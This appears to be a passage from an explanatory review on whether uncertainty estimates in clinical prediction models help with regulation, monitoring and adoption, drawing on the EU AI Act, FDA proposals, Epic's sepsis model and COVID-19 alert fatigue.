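Advocates hope that uncertainty estimates will reassure regulators, but the 2025 survey found that regulations rarely mention them explicitly. Such estimates could help meet the EU AI Act's duties on accuracy, information for users and human oversight, but the Act doesn't clearly require them. A flag on doubtful predictions would help the pharmacist decide when to override the kidney model. But the maker could probably also meet the Act's duties by stating the model's overall accuracy, explaining where it performs badly and giving staff a way to override it.

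The FDA has proposed testing whether a generative device can identify questions it can't answer reliably. This comes closer to a requirement, but it wouldn't apply to an ordinary risk score.

Uncertainty estimates could help with monitoring. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest counting indeterminate cases every week or month and, if there are too many, updating the model under a plan agreed in advance. The count would give an earlier warning than patients' outcomes, but it would miss changes that leave the inputs looking normal.

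Regulators would also need to examine the cases a model declines. In the earlier example, a model halved its error rate from 10% to 5% by passing 200 of 1,000 scans to a radiologist. If its maker advertised only the 5%, the product would look better than an equally good competitor that attempted every scan. The maker should report both the error rate and the share of scans the model answered.

### Does it bring more models into use?

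Several papers say that a lack of uncertainty estimates holds back adoption. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* says that overconfident wrong predictions make people sceptical and hinder clinical use. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, blames the gap between methods that explain a prediction and methods that measure its uncertainty. These claims are plausible, but they aren't based on comparing the same model with and without uncertainty estimates to see how often hospitals adopt it or how long clinicians keep using it.

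Such a comparison would be difficult now because few models state their uncertainty, and the 2025 survey describes real-world deployment of these methods as limited. Many researchers don't even report the uncertainty in a model's overall performance, which is much easier to calculate. *Radiomics Using Fused PET and CT Data for Prognostic and Diagnostic Modeling* found that 71 of 100 studies of head and neck cancer gave no usable measure of that uncertainty.

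Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals with a simple score, which suggests that uncertainty estimates aren't necessary for wide adoption. Many published models never get far enough for clinicians to distrust them, because they lack a complete formula, an organisation to maintain them or a connection to hospital records, none of which an uncertainty estimate provides.

Stating uncertainty might do more to keep a model in use once a hospital has installed it. Banerji and colleagues note that COVID-19 patients set off so many false sepsis alarms that some hospitals switched off their alert systems. A model that could detect that these patients were unlike those it was trained on might have withheld its alerts for them and stayed on for everyone else.
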